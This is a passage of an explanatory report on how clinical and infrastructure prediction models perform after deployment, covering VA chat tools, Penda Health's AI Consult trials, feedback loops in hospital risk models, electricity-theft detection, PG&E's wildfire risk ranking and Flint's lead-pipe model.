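*Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), by the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), examined two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, into which staff can paste patient information. In a sample of the clinical prompts that staff had shared with one another, the most common tasks were drafting notes and summarising care. The VA does not label text from these tools in the medical record, so it can't say how often they introduce errors, and investigators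 can't trace an error back to a tool or count its copies.

The VA had classified its ambient scribe as high-impact, which triggers requirements such as testing before launch and human oversight. It did not classify the chat tools this way, although staff used them for similar work. VA leaders compared the tools to search engines and emphasised each user's responsibility, but the comparison seems weak because a search engine does not write text that goes straight into a patient's record. The department agreed to recommendations on oversight, safeguards and monitoring, though to one of them only in principle.

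### How Penda Health got clinicians to respond to alerts

The Kenyan study of AI Consult shows how much can depend on work done after the software goes live. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics in Nairobi, although the two groups in its tables add up to 39,579. Most patients at these clinics see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda randomly gave about half of its officers access to AI Consult, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o. For the others, the tool ran silently. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

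During the first month, from January 30 to February 28, 2025, officers received training but little encouragement to use the tool. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert still unresolved, so showing the alerts had made little difference. Penda's reviewers thought most of the red alerts were good.

Staff then watched officers at work and found that responses had become slow with many officers using the system at once, and some arrived too late to be useful. Earlier testing had missed this. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Some officers also wrote their notes after the patient had left to collect medicine, so Penda coached them to write during the visit. Respected colleagues at each clinic helped others use the tool, and each officer could see how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'.

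In the main period, from March 1 to April 18, the share of visits with unresolved red alerts fell to 20% among officers with AI Consult and stayed at 40% among those without it. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which group they came from. The table shows how much less often officers with AI Consult made errors.

| Type of error | First month | Main period |
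|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

These are relative reductions. For treatment, the main-period figure is a drop from errors in roughly 57% of visits to 49%. The first-month reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors were too small to distinguish from chance, so evaluators who stopped at the end of February could have concluded that the tool barely worked.

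It is unclear from the study how much of the later improvement came from coaching, because Penda was also improving the prompts, alert thresholds and speed. The confidence intervals for the two periods also overlap. The fall in unresolved alerts is clearer evidence that officers had begun to act on the advice. The share of visits whose first response included a red alert also fell, from 45% to 35%, which suggests that officers were learning from the tool, or at least learning to write notes that didn't trigger red alerts.

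The tool had benefits, but the median visit took 16.4 minutes with it and 13.0 without it. Among patients who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. But during the first month, an infant with low oxygen died after the tool had produced several red alerts. Such alerts were not yet reliably visible to officers, and Penda could not establish whether the clinician had seen them.

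### Better notes without clearly better care

In the study by Korom and colleagues, physicians rated written records. AI Consult encourages officers to write fuller records, which can make the same care look better. The study by Abaluck and colleagues shows how large this problem can be.

At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, health workers examined patients and wrote a care plan, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician independently examined and treated the same patients, then rated both plans without being told which was which. The study covered 660 visits, and the order of the two plans was properly randomised in 491 of them.

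The health workers changed their prescriptions in 54% of cases and said the model had helped them provide better care in 95%. The physicians who had seen the patients found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the feedback lowered that share by a non-significant 0.9 percentage points. Senior doctors also rated the plans for 59 patients from the written notes. These patients were chosen because their plans had serious problems or had changed a lot. The share of plans with errors fell by 15.8 points in the senior doctors' ratings, but by a non-significant 3.6 points in the ratings of the physicians who had seen the same patients. The senior doctors may have understood long-term risks better, but they could not know what the health worker had failed to ask or write down.

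Laboratory tests did not clearly support the more favourable view. The feedback led health workers to order fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for urinary infections and anaemia, and did not help them find more patients with any of the three conditions. The model's advice improved when the researchers gave it the symptoms the physician had recorded, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.

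Human review did little to filter the advice. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking those that brought their plans closer to the physician's. They reported a model error in 0.5% of visits, yet 56% said in a final survey that the model sometimes made errors. They had to write an explanation to report an error during a visit, which probably discouraged them from doing so.

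Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues measured patient outcomes in a later trial at Penda, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the AI may have had a small benefit but probably not a large one.

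Expert reviewers again preferred the notes and treatment plans of officers with AI. They also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers considered 71.6% of these decisions unjustified.

The trial offered no incentives to use the tool, so it was more like the earlier study's first month than its main period. That could explain part of the weak result, but the two studies also measured different things. Even with coaching, the earlier study had found no clear difference in how patients felt. The tool could still have helped in some cases, even with an average effect close to zero. A clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that it had helped her recognise that a child she would otherwise have sent home needed a specialist.

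### When the model changes

A vendor can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name or screens, so a hospital may be using a different system from the one it tested. None of the three scribes in Fox and colleagues' study provided a version number, so the researchers, who collected some notes in June 2026 and most in August, could label them only by date. If a hospital's error rate changed between two dates, its staff could not easily tell whether the cause was the software or the patients.

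No published study seems to have measured how an unannounced update changed a clinical language model's error rate. Smaller changes are easier to document. For example, Copilot Chat could not search the web when the VA's inspector general reviewed it, but the VA had enabled web search by the time the report came out. Web search may have made answers more current, but it also gave the tool sources that earlier tests had not covered. Even the Penda trial leaves its model version unclear. It lists the May 2025 release of GPT-4o but enrolled its first patients on April 22, so either the model changed in the early weeks or the description is imprecise.

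Many published error rates, including those from the Ontario tests and both Penda studies, describe older models. OpenAI has since released much stronger models than GPT-4o. The notes that Fox and colleagues collected in 2026 are the best guide to current scribes, and they still contained many errors. It is hard to tell whether scribes have improved, because earlier audits counted errors differently. A newer decision-support model might well give better advice, but it would still depend on what the clinician types and whether they act on the answer.

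### Tools that hospitals dropped

Hospitals also abandon AI tools that have caused no known harm. *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) describes health systems dropping products that patients ignored or that Epic's own software had made redundant, including a virtual navigator at Baptist Health and AI fall cameras at Renown. Low use or redundancy does not show that a tool was unsafe or inaccurate.

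Penda had a similar experience with the first version of AI Consult, which officers had to open by clicking a button. They used it in only about 60% of visits, although an internal audit of 100 cases found no unsafe advice. Penda then rebuilt the tool to run automatically. Scribes have the opposite problem, because doctors may happily keep using one that saves them time even if some of its notes contain errors they haven't noticed.

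## Predictions that change the data used to judge them

A prediction can create a feedback loop by prompting a clinician to prevent the predicted event. Suppose a model warns that a patient will probably deteriorate overnight. A nurse calls a doctor, the doctor orders fluids and antibiotics, and the patient is stable in the morning. The record now shows an alert with no deterioration after it, just as it would for a false alarm.

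Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients set off an alert, and 40 of them would deteriorate without extra treatment. The treatment halves that number.

| Per 1,000 patients | Alerts hidden | Staff act on alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an alert | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, patients who deteriorate | 40 | 20 |
| Patients who deteriorate without an alert | 40 | 40 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
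| Sensitivity | 50% | 33% |

The model is the same in both columns. In the second, 20 fewer patients deteriorate, but both accuracy figures are lower. Guan and colleagues describe a standard monitoring rule that reports degradation when a model's measured accuracy drops more than a set margin below its validation accuracy. With a margin of ten percentage points, the rule would report a fault in a model that was helping patients.

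Lenert, Matheny and Walsh described this problem in their 2019 paper *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, and later researchers have adopted the phrase. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) points out that the models that lead to the most successful treatment may end up with the lowest measured accuracy. Doctors could then lose trust in models that are helping their patients.

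The size of the effect depends on how many alerts staff act on. If they act on only a quarter, 35 of the 100 flagged patients deteriorate and the positive predictive value barely changes. Alert fatigue is bad for patients, but it leaves the data closer to what they would have been without the model.

A vendor could also blame the feedback loop for any disappointing result. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, suggest that it could help explain findings such as the low accuracy of Epic's first sepsis model in Michigan, which caught only a third of septic stays. The model's true sensitivity could have been 60% only if staff had prevented about two thirds of all the sepsis it flagged. This is hard to believe, and the later finding that the scores followed doctors' orders is a better explanation.

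### What a model learns from treated patients

Retraining on a misleading statistic can create a real fault in the model. If the hospital in the table refits its model to the second column, the new model will give patients with these warning signs a 20% risk. With an alert threshold of 30%, it will stop flagging them. Staff will then stop giving the extra treatment, 40 patients will deteriorate as before, and the next refit will put the risk back at 40%. The model would then flag these patients again, and the cycle would repeat.

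Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, prove that repeated retraining can lead to this kind of permanent oscillation, or can settle at a score that predicts its own effect. For an example of settling, suppose a patient's untreated risk is 50% and doctors treat more intensively when the score is higher, so that

actual risk = 50% − 0.8 × score.

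The first score is 50%, which leads to full treatment and an actual risk of 10%. The second model therefore gives a score of 10%, doctors do little, and the risk rises to 42%. The next scores are 42%, 16% and 37%, and later ones slowly approach 28%. That score is accurate, because patients who get it have a risk of 28%, but they get much less treatment than their untreated risk of 50% would justify. If doctors' response to each extra point on the score lowered the risk by a point or more, the scores would not settle unless the first one happened to equal the resulting risk.

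The proof assumes that each new model uses only the latest period's data and that nothing else changes. A hospital that pooled equal amounts of old and new data in the first example would estimate the risk at 30%, which is still too low. Liley and colleagues compare the problem to influenza vaccination. If a vaccination campaign succeeds, influenza looks like a small risk in the next year's data, and someone who trusted those data might cancel the campaign.

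Hospitals can't avoid the problem by never retraining, because outside changes also make models less accurate. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every prediction model has an expiry date, usually unstated, and notes that researchers increasingly accept the need for regular updates.

### A simulation with 130,000 intensive care admissions

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, estimated how much damage such loops could do. They used records of 130,000 intensive care admissions at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to simulate what would have happened if doctors had acted on a model's predictions. They varied how often doctors followed the predictions and how well the treatment worked. With sensitivity fixed at 90%, they measured the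 loss of specificity in two scenarios and the loss of "effective accuracy" in a third.

In the first scenario, the hospital used a model that predicts death and then retrained it once. The retrained model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity. If these are percentage points, it would produce 81 to 351 more false alarms for every 900 patients who survive.

In the second scenario, a hospital uses a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, and later builds one that predicts death. Kidney injury can lead to death, so preventing it also changes which patients die. The new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity even though nobody had used it before.

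In the third scenario, both models ran at once, and each lowered the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains that acting on one model's predictions makes the other's obsolete. If a doctor changes a patient's drugs because of a kidney warning at eight o'clock, a risk of death calculated from the same data no longer describes that patient. New measurements would fix this, but they can be expensive or impractical.

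The ranges are wide because the losses depend on doctors' behaviour, which a hospital rarely knows in advance. The simulation also covered only yes-or-no predictions from tabular intensive care data. The simulation is good evidence that retraining can make a model worse and that a hospital can't judge each model in isolation, but poor evidence of how much accuracy any particular hospital has lost. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every case.

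### Pessimistic predictions that come true

A model can also make its own predictions come true. If doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome, those patients do worse, and the model looks more accurate.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of a hospital that wants to reduce the use of radiotherapy in patients with terminal cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and gives radiotherapy only to patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital withholds the treatment from the patients it would help most.

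Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. If everyone receives radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive for six months. Without it, only 20 of the second group do. Under the new policy, 20 fewer patients therefore survive for six months, while the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when a change in AUROC is a good sign in a simplified setting. Doctors in this setting used to treat either everyone or no one, and now decide whom to treat based on a single yes-or-no feature of the patient.

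| Before the model | With the model, doctors treat only | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one treated | Patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |
| Everyone treated | Patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| No one treated | Patients with the best outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone treated | Patients with the best outlook | Harm | Benefit |

A rise in AUROC accompanies harm in two rows and benefit in the other two, so a hospital can't tell from the rise which one occurred unless it also knows how it treated these patients before.

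Calibration does not solve the problem either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after launch, it has had no effect on outcomes. Either doctors treat the same patients as before, or the treatment makes no difference to the patients whose care has changed. This contradicts the usual view that stable calibration is a sign of success. The proof assumes that the patients are otherwise the same before and after launch, so in practice an outside change could cancel the effect of treatment and restore calibration by coincidence.

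Retraining can make a self-fulfilling prediction worse. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model used to decide who may receive ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The rule excludes patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. For patients with severe lung failure after a stem cell transplant, the model predicts 9%. The rule excludes them, they die, and a model retrained on their records predicts 0%. If ECMO improves in the meantime, the hospital will not find out that it could now save some patients like them.

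Both examples are hypothetical, so they show that the mechanism is possible but not how often it occurs. But the conditions for it exist. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say that doctors use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer partly to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. Their numerical experiments also produced harmful self-fulfilling predictions without extreme treatment effects.

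A self-fulfilling prediction need not be harmful. The University of Pennsylvania's cancer model prompts doctors to discuss end-of-life care with patients at high risk of dying. If a patient then chooses comfort over another round of chemotherapy and dies somewhat sooner, the prediction will count as correct, but the patient may have received the care they wanted.

### Electricity theft and the customers nobody inspects

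Utilities have a related problem when they look for stolen electricity. Their inspections determine whether an outcome is recorded, rather than changing the outcome as a doctor's treatment does, because the company doesn't know whether a customer is stealing unless a technician opens the meter.

Utilities call electricity that customers use but are not billed for "non-technical losses". The causes include theft, faulty meters and billing errors. *On the Reduction of Biases in Big Data Sets* (Glauner, State and colleagues, 2018) reports that these losses can reach 40% of the electricity distributed in countries such as Brazil and India. The share is much lower in Spain. Coma-Puig and Carmona developed a system with Naturgy, a utility with four million electricity customers there, and describe it in *Bridging the Gap between Energy Consumption and Distribution through Non-Technical Loss Detection*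 (2019).

Naturgy used to choose which customers to inspect by simple rules, such as visiting those who had used no electricity for months. Many of these visits were to empty houses or holiday homes. It also revisited people it had caught stealing before, which often uncovered more theft but no new kinds of it.

The new system trains a model made of decision trees on past visits and uses it to score all customers in a chosen group. The company sends technicians to the customers with the highest scores, and the results become training data for the next round. Visits that find fraud or a faulty meter count as positive cases, and visits that find nothing count as negative. If a customer refuses to let the technician in, the case gets no label, although Coma-Puig and Carmona consider such customers likely to be causing losses.

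Past choices about whom to inspect affect what a model predicts. Suppose two districts have the same rate of theft. In the first, technicians visit 500 customers with suspicious meters and catch 100 stealing. In the second, they make 500 routine visits and catch 10. A model given the district but not the reason for each visit will predict that theft is ten times as common in the first district. The company then sends its technicians there, finds more theft, and collects no data from the second district that could correct the mistake.

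Similarly, Naturgy's model overestimated the risk in the Madrid region, where the company had the most recorded cases, so the researchers built one model for Madrid and another for the rest of Spain. In a model for Galicia, the most important input was the customer's town, and none of the top ten concerned electricity consumption.

Naturgy's best hit rates were still high. Technicians found a loss in up to 36% of visits to customers with a contract, and in more than 50% of visits in several campaigns among former customers without one. The best model at another Spanish utility reached 21%. For a rough comparison, *A Human-in-the-Loop Approach based on Explainability to Improve NTL Detection* (Coma-Puig and Carmona, 2020) reports that past visits of all kinds to homes in one Spanish region turned up about 10,500 cases and almost 300,000 customers without a problem, a rate of 3.4%.

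The highest hit rates come from the best campaigns, and the researchers acknowledge that the system did not succeed consistently. They also found that validation overestimated field success, because a random sample of past visits has the same biases as the rest. More fundamentally, a hit rate is a positive predictive value, so it does not measure how much theft the company missed among customers it never visited.

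Glauner and colleagues tried to correct for past choices of whom to inspect, using data on 150,700 customers of a Brazilian utility. They gave less weight to inspections of over-represented kinds of customer. If a region has 10% of the customers but 40% of the inspections, each of its inspections gets a weight of one quarter. Correcting for the share of positive cases, the location and the type of customer raised the AUROC in steps from 0.60 to 0.74.

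That is a large gain, but the researchers measured it on customers whom the utility had chosen to inspect, and they left building an unbiased test set for future work. Weights also cannot help with a type of customer that nobody has inspected. More data of the same kind would not solve the problem either. *Is Big Data Sufficient for a Reliable Detection of Non-Technical Losses?* (2017) found such biases in a Brazilian dataset with 820,000 inspection results and concluded that they make the models unreliable.

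### Random inspections and held-out patients

A utility can break the loop by choosing some inspections at random. The results show how common theft is among all customers, including those to whom the model gives low scores. However, random visits find fewer cases and inconvenience more honest customers. If 3% of customers are causing losses, 100 random visits will find about three of them, while 100 visits in Naturgy's best campaign among customers with a contract would have found 36. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a small share of visits. Naturgy already accepts some less profitable campaigns in areas without known cases, and it visits every area periodically so that customers know it is watching, but it does not choose these visits at random.

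Hospitals can do something similar by withholding a model's scores for a random group of patients, who receive ordinary care. They then train the next model on this group, because the scores have not influenced its outcomes. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Doctors use the score to decide who should take aspirin, which lowers the risk but carries a slight risk of its own. Women in the held-out group would get aspirin only if their doctors recommended it without the score.

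In the ward example, withholding alerts to measure the untreated risk raises an ethical problem. If the hospital withholds the alert from 100 of every 1,000 flagged patients, about 40 of them deteriorate, compared with 20 if staff had seen the alerts. The hospital therefore accepts about 20 preventable deteriorations to get an estimate of the untreated risk with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 30% to 50%. Withholding the alert from only ten patients would lead to about two preventable deteriorations, but the interval would run from about 10% to 70%, too wide to be of much use.

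Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that going without a held-out group is often less ethical than having one, because a badly retrained model harms everyone who depends on it. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that if the held-out group is a suitable size, the total cost grows no faster than the population to the power of two thirds. With eight times as many patients, the total cost would be about four times as high, whereas the cost of a lasting error in the model would be eight times as high.

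The argument is convincing for the population as a whole, but the patients in the held-out group take the risk and others get most of the benefit. Withholding a score is easier to justify when nobody knows whether it helps, as with many hospital models. The trial at MetroHealth in Cleveland already had a held-out group, because doctors could see the sepsis warning for only some of the flagged patients.

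### Records of treatment and causal estimates

An easier remedy is to record who received a prediction and what staff did next. Vaid and colleagues conclude that hospitals may have to record the use of models if they want to keep building new ones. Balcarcel and colleagues add that such records help to interpret a fall in accuracy. If staff nearly always followed the model's advice, the fall may be a sign of success. However, staff have to document more, and it may be unclear whether a doctor ordered antibiotics because of the alert or would have done so anyway.

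Records alone do not show what would have happened without treatment. Retraining the model only on flagged patients whom nobody treated does not solve this, because doctors do not choose those patients at random. Suppose they treat the 60 of the 100 flagged patients who look sickest, 34 of whom would otherwise have deteriorated. Treatment halves that number to 17, and six of the 40 untreated patients also deteriorate. A model retrained on all 100 patients would learn a risk of 23%, and one retrained on only the untreated patients would learn 15%, even further from the true untreated risk of 40%. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues therefore insist that a hospital must create its held-out group deliberately.

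Causal methods try to correct for doctors' choices. The model predicts what would happen to a patient with or without a particular treatment, rather than what usually happens to such patients. One technique gives extra weight to patients whose treatment, or lack of it, was unlikely for their condition. If only one in five very sick patients went untreated, each untreated patient counts five times in the estimate of untreated risk. This works only if the record contains everything that influenced both the doctor's decision and the outcome. If a doctor treated a patient because of their grey skin and nobody wrote that down, the estimate would be wrong and the data would show no sign of it. Balcarcel and colleagues prefer data from randomised trials for this reason, and note that causal methods also need detailed records and considerable computing power.

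Instead of judging a model by its accuracy, hospitals can randomly give it to some wards or clinicians and compare their patients' outcomes with those of patients treated without it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this the best way to show that a model is safe to use. Such trials are expensive, and Balcarcel and colleagues warn that one can take years, during which patients and treatments may change so much that the model needs an update and another trial.

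## Work targets and politics that displaced the model

A randomised trial can show that using a model improves decisions, but the organisation may later stop using it or send its crews to places the model did not prioritise. A Californian electric utility ranked its power lines by wildfire risk, then did most of its extra tree work on lines with lower scores. The city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a model that had helped it find lead pipes. Testing the accuracy of either model would not have revealed these problems.

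### A wildfire ranking and a mileage target

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies power to about 16 million people in northern California. Broken equipment and trees that touch PG&E's lines can start fires. In 2020 the company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over the 2018 Camp Fire, which destroyed the town of Paradise.

In 2019 PG&E began a programme of enhanced tree work on the about 25,500 miles of local power lines in areas of high fire danger. Crews cleared all branches above the lines and removed more of the trees that might fall on them. The target for the first year was 2,455 miles.

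The company already had a model for deciding where to start. PG&E's *Response to Request for a Final Report* (2021) explains that the model ranked circuits (stretches of power line) by combining the chance that a fire would start and the damage it would do. *E3 Review of PG&E's 2021 Wildfire Distribution Risk Model* (Orans, DeBenedictis and colleagues, 2021) describes the part that predicted fires as a regression on weather, vegetation and equipment data, so it was conventional statistics, like Epic's first sepsis model.

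Courthouse News reports that PG&E had identified 100 circuits with much higher risk scores than 596 others. About 59% of the enhanced work in 2019 was on the lower-risk circuits, although the 100 riskiest circuits got 41% of the work while making up only 14% of the total. More seriously, 92% of the miles that PG&E counted towards its target through November 2019 needed no tree trimming.

A mile counted the same whether it ran through forest or open grass. Suppose a wooded mile takes a crew four days, a bare mile takes one, and the company has 5,000 crew-days. If it works only on wooded lines, it finishes 1,250 miles, about half the target. To report 2,455 miles, it has to do about 850 wooded miles and 1,600 bare ones. This almost doubles the reported mileage but cuts the work that prevents fires by a third.

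### How the monitor noticed

PG&E was on probation for crimes connected with a gas pipeline explosion that killed eight people in San Bruno in 2010. The court had appointed a monitor, the lawyer Mark Filip, and in 2019 it extended his work to wildfire prevention. His team inspected lines without warning and compared PG&E's risk ranking with the places where crews had worked.

In an October 2020 letter to the judge, Filip said the findings "strongly suggest" that PG&E had put inspection targets ahead of reducing risk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *PG&E didn’t prioritize meaningfully reducing fire risk, monitor says*. The letter describes a similar problem with transmission towers. By the end of August, PG&E had done none of the enhanced climbing inspections it had planned for 967 structures in high-risk areas, but it had done about 1,000 climbing inspections elsewhere.

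The easy miles may also have distorted the monitor's measure of quality. Filip's team had found 11.4 missed hazards per mile in early summer 2019 and 1.1 that autumn, after PG&E improved its training. In 2020 the figure rose to 4.82, which suggested that crews were getting careless again. Filip thought one reason for the rise might be that PG&E had counted so many miles with few trees in 2019.

Later figures support him. *Request for Critiques* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2021) attaches the monitor's final report, which gives the number of trees his team inspected, so errors can be counted per tree as well as per mile.

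| Enhanced work inspected by the monitor | Autumn 2019 | 2020 | 2021 (to November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles inspected | 324 | 42 | 200 |
| Trees per mile | 78 | 268 | 162 |
| Problems per mile | 1.1 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| Problems per 100 trees | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Crews made about as many mistakes per tree in 2020 as in autumn 2019, but the inspected miles had more than three times as many trees. Differences in the number of trees per mile may also explain part of the apparent improvement in autumn 2019. The monitor still considered the results inadequate. He estimated that in 2021 PG&E's crews missed about 60,000 trees across all its high-risk areas, including those that had received only routine work.

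### What PG&E replied

PG&E answered in November 2020 that it "did not programmatically target low-risk line miles", according to Courthouse News' *PG&E Denies Prioritizing Cleanup in Low Fire-Risk Areas*. It said it had never meant to schedule work by risk score alone, and that it also considered weather, permits, worker availability, community preferences and other work in the area. But it agreed that it must give the riskiest areas more weight.

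Those constraints are real, since a crew cannot cut trees without a permit, but they don't explain why so many of the counted miles needed no trimming. The monitor wrote that PG&E had departed from its risk model as it pushed to meet the target. The public evidence doesn't establish whether managers chose easy miles deliberately or got them as a result of rewarding mileage.

The work moved even further from the risk ranking in 2020. According to the final report, the share of enhanced work done in the riskiest 10% of line miles fell from 18.6% in 2019 to 6.3% in 2020. Crews choosing miles at random would have done about 10% of their work there.

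The California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution M-4852* (2021) found the same problem using a different measure. PG&E had given the state three different risk rankings between September 2020 and January 2021, and under each one, less than 5% of the year's work was on the 20 riskiest circuits. The commission said it had discovered this through "persistent inquiry" and that PG&E had not reported it.

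Easy miles do not explain 2020 well, because the annual goal had dropped to 1,800 miles and the share of miles that needed no trimming had fallen from 77% in late 2019 to 57% by a preliminary count. PG&E later gave three other reasons, which the California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution M-4864* (2022) summarises.

The first was unfinished work from 2019, which crews completed before the company settled its plan for 2020. The second was a new ranking that gave equal weight to five factors: wildfire, capacity, reliability, safety and deliberate power shutoffs. Suppose one circuit scores 100 for wildfire and 20 for each of the other factors, while another scores 20 for wildfire and 60 for each of the others. Their averages are 36 and 52, so crews would go to the second circuit first, although its wildfire score is a fifth as high.

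The third reason was the goal of doing 50% of the work on the riskier half of the circuits. If the circuits are similar in length, a company that ignored risk would meet that goal on average.

It therefore seems that PG&E's mileage target rewarded the wrong work in 2019, and that in 2020 the company diluted the wildfire ranking and set a risk goal too weak to correct for it. The monitor's final report says PG&E had largely met its numerical targets, but calls this "formalistic compliance" because the work did not reduce risk to the same degree.

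### The machine-learning model that replaced the ranking

For 2021, PG&E introduced a machine-learning model with four parts. The first estimates where a failing power line could start a fire, and the second where contact with vegetation could. The third estimates the damage, using simulations of how fires spread and scores based on data from the state fire agency. The last part combines the results, following the general rule

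risk = probability of ignition × consequence.

The first two parts use a method called maximum entropy, or MaxEnt. It looks for a probability distribution over all locations on the grid whose average conditions match those at the places where past fires started. Many distributions can satisfy this requirement, so the method picks the most even one. In general form,

*p*(location) = exp(λ₁*f*₁ + … + λₖ*f*ₖ) / *Z*

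where each *f* is a condition at the location, such as wind speed or tree height, each λ is a fitted weight, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The method suits rare events because it assumes little beyond what the few known cases show.

Orans and colleagues, whom PG&E paid to review the model, found that it predicted fire locations better than the old regression, which had performed poorly. They considered it suitable for deciding where to work, but wanted PG&E to compare MaxEnt with other methods and noted that the model could not estimate how much risk a particular measure would remove. They focused mostly on the two ignition parts. The review's scope did not include checking the fire simulations or the state's damage scores, although the damage estimates have a relatively large effect on the final ranking.

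The reviewers also asked for a list of places where the new model had changed PG&E's plans. The company could not provide one because it kept no record of its plans before and after experts saw the model's results. The reviewers judged that those experts were not yet learning much from the model.

PG&E changed how it used the rankings at about the same time. From late 2020, a committee led by its chief risk officer, Sumeet Singh, had to approve the work plans. The company multiplied the risk scores by a factor for tree density, which moved miles with few or no trees down the list. Its new goal was to do more than 80% of the work on the riskiest 20% of line segments.

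By the end of 2021, crews had done 98% of their enhanced work there. The mileage was about the same as in 2020, but PG&E expected the number of higher-risk trees removed to rise from 167,765 to 252,542.

The new rules probably did more than the new model to move the crews. PG&E could have used the old regression to send them to the 100 riskiest circuits in 2019, and the monitor credits the committee and Singh with the change. The state ended its enhanced oversight of the programme in late 2022.

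The new goal also has a weakness, because PG&E produces the ranking it depends on and could meet the goal by revising the ranking instead of moving crews. That concern is reasonable, since the company had submitted three rankings in five months. The commission required a senior officer to confirm which model PG&E was using. But commission staff found that PG&E had not compared the model's results before and after the tree work, so the 98% shows where crews went but not how much risk they removed.

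### What the state's safety monitor has said since

The state appointed its own safety monitor, the consultancy Filsinger Energy Partners, in 2022. The firm's *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2025) says that updated wildfire models and new equipment-failure models had improved PG&E's ability to prioritise investment and maintenance. The firm also says that, unless stated otherwise, it did not independently confirm the facts PG&E gave it, so its approval is weaker evidence than the court monitor's field inspections.

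Filsinger Energy Partners' *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2026) says that PG&E was periodically updating its main wildfire models and developing new ones for fires that spread through cities. An internal review had found that its substation risk models did not adequately cover small but critical equipment, such as protective relays, which detect faults.

Fires started by PG&E's equipment fell from a peak of 1,382 in 2021 to 879 in 2025, and none in 2025 burned more than 100 acres. The risk models and settings that cut the power within moments of a fault may both have contributed. The consultancy credits the settings with preventing 65% of ignitions. PG&E also attributes some of its improved reliability in 2025 to milder weather. These totals don't show how much of the decline came from better targeting.

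Practical obstacles still keep crews from following a ranking. In February 2026 PG&E had about 167,000 active constraints on its tree work, more than a third of them environmental permits. Roughly 40,000 had been active for over 360 days.

### How the Flint model searched for lead

Flint changed its water source in 2014 without treating the new water properly, and the water corroded the city's pipes. Residents drank water with elevated levels of lead for nearly two years. The state and federal governments later provided more than $125 million to replace service lines, the pipes that connect each home to the water main. The dangerous lines, which could be lead or galvanised steel, were hard to find.

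The city's records consisted of over 100,000 handwritten index cards and a set of annotated maps. *ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) compared them with what crews and inspectors found. Among 1,489 homes listed as having copper pipes, 24% had lead in at least one part of the line. Among 2,034 listed as unknown, 90% did, and among the 84 listed simply as lead, 65% did.

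The researchers built a model that uses a home's age, value and location, along with the records and other data, to predict the chance that the home has a dangerous pipe. The model's first layer combines many small decision trees, as Epic's second sepsis model does. The second layer adjusts the predictions for each voting precinct, because nearby homes resemble each other in ways the data may not capture.

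Some precincts had only a few known pipes, so the model pulls their estimates towards the city average. A simplified version of this adjustment is

estimate = (*n* × local rate + *k* × city rate) / (*n* + *k*)

where *n* is the number of pipes checked in the precinct and *k* sets how strongly the city average counts. If *k* is 10 and the city rate is 75%, two digs that both find lead give an estimate of 79%, while 200 such digs give 99%.

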